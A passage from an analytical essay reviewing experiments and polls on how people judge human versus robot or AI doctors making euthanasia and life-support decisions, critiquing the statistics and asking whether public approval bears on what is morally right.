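Legislators would probably want to know what the public would accept before letting Anna use such a device or a machine with more discretion. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) came closest to finding out in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. Across eight experiments, 5,837 participants read a short story about a patient and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they approved of what a human or robot doctor did. The patient asked to die in only one of the experiments.

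### When the patient cannot ask

The first two experiments used a story set in 2051. Andy has been in a coma for five years after a road accident and will probably never wake. His doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on. Among 628 English speakers, approval of turning it off was 0.76 points lower when the doctor was a robot than when the doctor was human. The gap was 0.52 points among 301 Czech speakers, some of whom the researchers recruited through science fiction groups. When the doctor kept life support on, neither sample showed a significant gap, meaning one that would rarely arise by chance if people judged robots and humans alike.

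On the whole, these participants preferred turning life support off, but they wanted a human to do it. They weren't simply hostile to robot doctors, because they didn't rate a robot lower for keeping Andy alive.

In three further experiments, one doctor made a recommendation and another made the decision, and in some teams an AI filled one or both roles. In two of the experiments, approval for turning off life support was lower when the team included an AI, by 0.57 points among 285 Finns and 0.77 points among 401 English speakers. The largest experiment, with 1,154 participants, tested every combination of human and machine. Approval again fell as machines took over more of the decision, but only when the decision was to turn life support off. A hospital might therefore lose some public approval if it let software recommend withdrawal, even if a doctor made the decision.

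### When the patient asks to die

Study 4 is the most relevant to Anna. Its 830 participants read about an elderly man with a terminal illness who can't breathe properly and repeatedly tells his doctor that he doesn't want to suffer any more. The doctor is either a human called Roger or a robot called Roger-X. Each participant read one version of the story, in which the doctor withholds treatment, withdraws it, gives pain relief that risks causing death, or directly ends the patient's life (which Laakasuo and colleagues call medically assisted death). The patient dies in every version.

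On average, participants approved of the robot 0.43 points less than the human. The gap was significant and exceeded 0.44 points for three of the four acts, including medically assisted death. For the fourth, withdrawing treatment, it was 0.29 points and not significant. The researchers left one of their six questions out of these figures, about whether the doctor did what was best for the patient, because the answers didn't fit with the rest.

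The paper's abstract, however, states that the gap disappeared when doctors carried out active euthanasia, which it takes to include both directly ending a patient's life and removing a respirator at the patient's demand. Study 4 doesn't show this, because participants approved significantly less of a robot directly ending the patient's life than of a doctor doing so. The paper's discussion also identifies medically assisted death as the act for which robots fared worst. The University of Turku's press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* (2025), repeated the abstract's claim. Anyone who read only the press release would think that people accept a robot ending a life on request as readily as a doctor doing so, but the data suggest they accept it less.

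### Does the request remove the gap?

Non-significant results also don't show that people treat robots and humans alike when a conscious patient asks them to withdraw treatment. The data are compatible with no gap, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. The table gives the 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the range of gaps that fit the data.

| Patient and act | Gap in favour of the human doctor | 95% interval |
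|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, life support withdrawn (English speakers) | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.04 |
| Unconscious, life support withdrawn (Czech speakers) | 0.52 | 0.14 to 0.90 |
| Conscious and asking to die, treatment withdrawn | 0.29 | −0.11 to 0.70 |
| Conscious and asking to die, all four acts together | 0.43 | 0.24 to 0.62 |

The third row is consistent with no gap, but also with the Czech gap and the average for all four acts. Only about 100 people read each version of the story. Based on the width of the interval, an experiment of this size would find a true gap of 0.43 points for withdrawing treatment significant only about 55 percent of the time. If the true gap were 0.43 for all four acts, there would be about a 90 percent chance that at least one of the four comparisons missed significance. Laakasuo and colleagues were most interested in withdrawal from the start, so they didn't pick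 it merely because it missed significance, but a single miss is still to be expected if the gap is the same for every act.

A better test compares the gaps directly, and the researchers' overall test found no significant variation in the gap among the four acts. The gap for withdrawal was 0.47 points smaller than in the first experiment, where the patient was unconscious, but a rough interval for that difference runs from −0.02 to 0.96. The two stories also differ in the patient's age, illness and suffering, so even a clear difference might not be due to the request.

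The same problem affects the suggestion that medically assisted death is a special case. When a robot performed it, approval was 0.35 points lower than for the other three acts, a statistically significant drop. When a human performed it, approval was 0.23 points lower, which was not significant. The two drops are too similar to show that people object to this act more when a robot performs it.

A more informative experiment would describe the same patient to everyone and randomly vary whether he had asked to die. It would also include a doctor who refuses the request. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether participants in Study 4 objected to what the robot did or would have rated a robot lower whatever it did. Study 4 also didn't compare a machine that only obeys with one that uses its own discretion, the distinction that matters most for Anna's assistant.

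### Competence and explanations

People may approve less of robots because they expect them to be worse at the job. In the fifth experiment, 1,089 participants learned that the doctor either worked with great precision or made constant mistakes. When the human and robot doctors were both competent, the gap in approval for turning off an unconscious patient's life support was 0.15 points. This was not significant, and the interval excluded gaps above 0.37. But there was a gap of 0.47 points for keeping life support on, where the first two experiments had found none. So describing the robot as competent didn't simply remove people's preference for a human.

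The sixth experiment compared only AI doctors. Its 1,097 participants rated their approval 0.21 points higher when the AI could explain how it reached decisions. Approval also rose with accuracy, and an increase of about 12 percentage points in accuracy would have made up for the AI's inability to explain. Both effects were small, and without a human doctor for comparison, the experiment can't show that poor explanations cause the gap in approval between human and AI doctors. Laakasuo and colleagues describe all their studies as exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently.

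An anonymous reviewer of their paper suggested that doubts about competence might matter more when a doctor stops treatment because keeping the patient alive leaves a chance of recovery if the prognosis is wrong. People who distrust the robot would therefore want it to continue treatment. For Anna, the worst errors would be misunderstanding her or misjudging her capacity. An excellent record of predicting who will wake from a coma wouldn't necessarily reassure people that a robot would avoid those errors.

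Some people would want a human even if the machine were better. In a November poll of 1,000 Croatians, about 3 percent said they would fully trust an AI diagnosis if it proved statistically more accurate (Xinhua, *Most Croats cautious about AI application in healthcare, education*, 2026). More than 60 percent rejected AI diagnosis, citing the need for human experience and empathy.

### Robots that respect a refusal

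Earlier experiments tested how people judge a nurse whose patient refuses medication. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023), a supervising doctor orders the nurse to medicate an unwilling patient, and the nurse either uses force or disobeys. The 135 participants in the first experiment rated a robot nurse 0.97 points lower than a human one for using force, but rated the two equally for respecting the refusal. In three larger experiments, the difference between robot and human again depended on whether the nurse used force.

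The researchers also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought force would be worse from a human, because a human would know what they were doing. Others preferred a human nurse because they could ask for a reason, or because the nurse could check the order with the doctor. The residents disagreed about who was responsible but were adamant that it wasn't the robot.

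Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the story for 524 participants, mostly in Brazil and Portugal. Their nurse either accepts the refusal or says that the patient will have to take the medication, but doesn't use force. Participants approved more of accepting the refusal (5.16 points against 4.54), and whether the nurse was a robot made no significant difference. But they held the robot 1.14 points less responsible for its decision. Both teams found that people want patients' refusals respected, but only Laakasuo and colleagues found that people judge robots more harshly for overriding them.

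These results suggest that people would want Anna's assistant to honour her refusal of treatment. They are much weaker evidence about a request to end her life, because a nurse can respect a refusal of medication by doing nothing. If the gap in Study 4 really is smaller for withdrawing treatment, that may be because withdrawal also honours a refusal. The experiment was too small to test this.

### Newer evidence

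Nobody appears to have repeated Study 4 by December 2026. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested a related question with 1,002 American adults. Their story involved diverting a runaway mine train so that it killed one miner instead of four. Whether the agent was a human repairman or a robot, 71.1 percent thought this permissible. Only 61.8 percent thought so when the story mentioned that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and 62.9 percent thought it permissible for the engineers to program it that way.

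Chen and Xie suggest that people may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or may object to giving a machine such a task. The miner hadn't agreed to die, so the result may not apply to a patient who asks to die. Still, everyone would know that a company had designed Anna's assistant, so results from a story about a robot doctor that never mentions its makers could overstate how readily people would accept her assistant.

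People do not always judge humans and machines alike in moral dilemmas. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, found that Chinese students rated an AI's behaviour as less moral than a human's when the choice was whether to divert a trolley. When the choice was whether to push someone in front of it, the ratings depended on what the agent did, not on whether it was a human or an AI. Results from one kind of dilemma are therefore a poor guide to another, and neither of these dilemmas involves consent.

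People seem more willing to let AI enforce moral rules than make moral decisions. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants' average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for making decisions. One reason they gave was that AI has no ulterior motives. This suggests the public might more readily accept software that checks whether doctors followed the safeguards than software that approves Anna's request.

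Recent polls on AI in ordinary medical care show a similar preference for human control. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60 percent of a nationally representative panel (Pasquini, 2026, *Methodology*) would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. Yet *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that most Americans are comfortable with AI contributing to decisions about their care, provided that human oversight remains. The two surveys may not conflict, since relying on AI sounds like more than letting it contribute. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71 percent thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and only 9 percent disagreed.

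### From what people accept to what is right

Public approval of a robot that ends lives wouldn't make it permissible. In the 1950s most Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people, but that was no evidence that such marriages were wrong. Chen and Xie acknowledge that surveys can't establish moral truths, though they can identify considerations that designers should think about. They add that someone still has to choose whether a machine should follow the standards people apply to humans, to machines or to the engineers who build them. That is a moral choice, so a survey can't settle it.

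Defenders of public opinion can point out that philosophers also rely on reactions to cases. Rachels expected readers to agree that a man who watches his cousin drown is as bad as one who drowns him. If such reactions count as evidence, it seems arbitrary to ignore those of the 830 people who read about Roger-X. The usual reply is that a reaction should count only if it survives reflection and doesn't depend on something irrelevant. Several findings give reason to doubt that these people's reactions meet the second condition.

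The robot's appearance is one irrelevant influence on people's judgments. In Laakasuo (2023), *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, 624 participants judged decisions in five dilemmas, one of them about euthanasia, alongside a picture of a human or one of four robots. They condemned the same decision to sacrifice one person for the greater good more strongly when the robot looked creepy. The wording of a question also affects people's answers. Laakasuo and colleagues cite an earlier survey in Croatia in which 18.6 percent agreed that severely suffering, dying people should be enabled to end their lives, while 40.1 percent agreed that the law should let physicians help an incurably ill patient in severe pain to do so on request. These statements differ in substance as well as wording, but a campaigner could quote either figure as the public's view of assisted suicide.

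Machines can also influence the moral views people might use to judge them. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that AI recommendations with reasons shifted moral judgements about as much as pressure from other people did. If chatbots argued for giving machines a larger role in assisted dying, approval could rise even if the case for it were no stronger.

None of this discredits the reasons people give, which are good or bad regardless of how many people accept them. The care-home residents who wanted someone they could question had a good argument, while an argument based on how creepy a robot looks is a bad one.

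Attitudes can also matter because they affect what people do. If patients feared that a hospital's software might end their lives, some might avoid the hospital or hide their despair from its staff, which would harm them even if the fear were unfounded. That risk is a legitimate reason for a legislature to move slowly.

But public unease is a weaker reason to overrule Anna if she prefers a machine. Mill would say that other people's distaste for her choice isn't a harm to them. And if she dreads the idea of a machine ending her life, other people's approval, however widespread, can't replace her consent.
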